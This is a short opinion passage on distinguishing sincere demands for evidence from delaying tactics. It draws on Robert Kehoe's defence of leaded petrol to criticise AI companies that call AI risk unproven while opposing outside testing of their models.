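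Officials can still distinguish a sincere request for evidence from a delaying tactic by asking the person making it which finding would change their mind, and whether they support rules that would let someone independent look for it. Robert Kehoe, who defended leaded petrol for decades, demanded proof of harm while his own laboratory did most of the research. A company that calls the risk from AI unproven while opposing outside testing of its models is helping to block the evidence it asks for.
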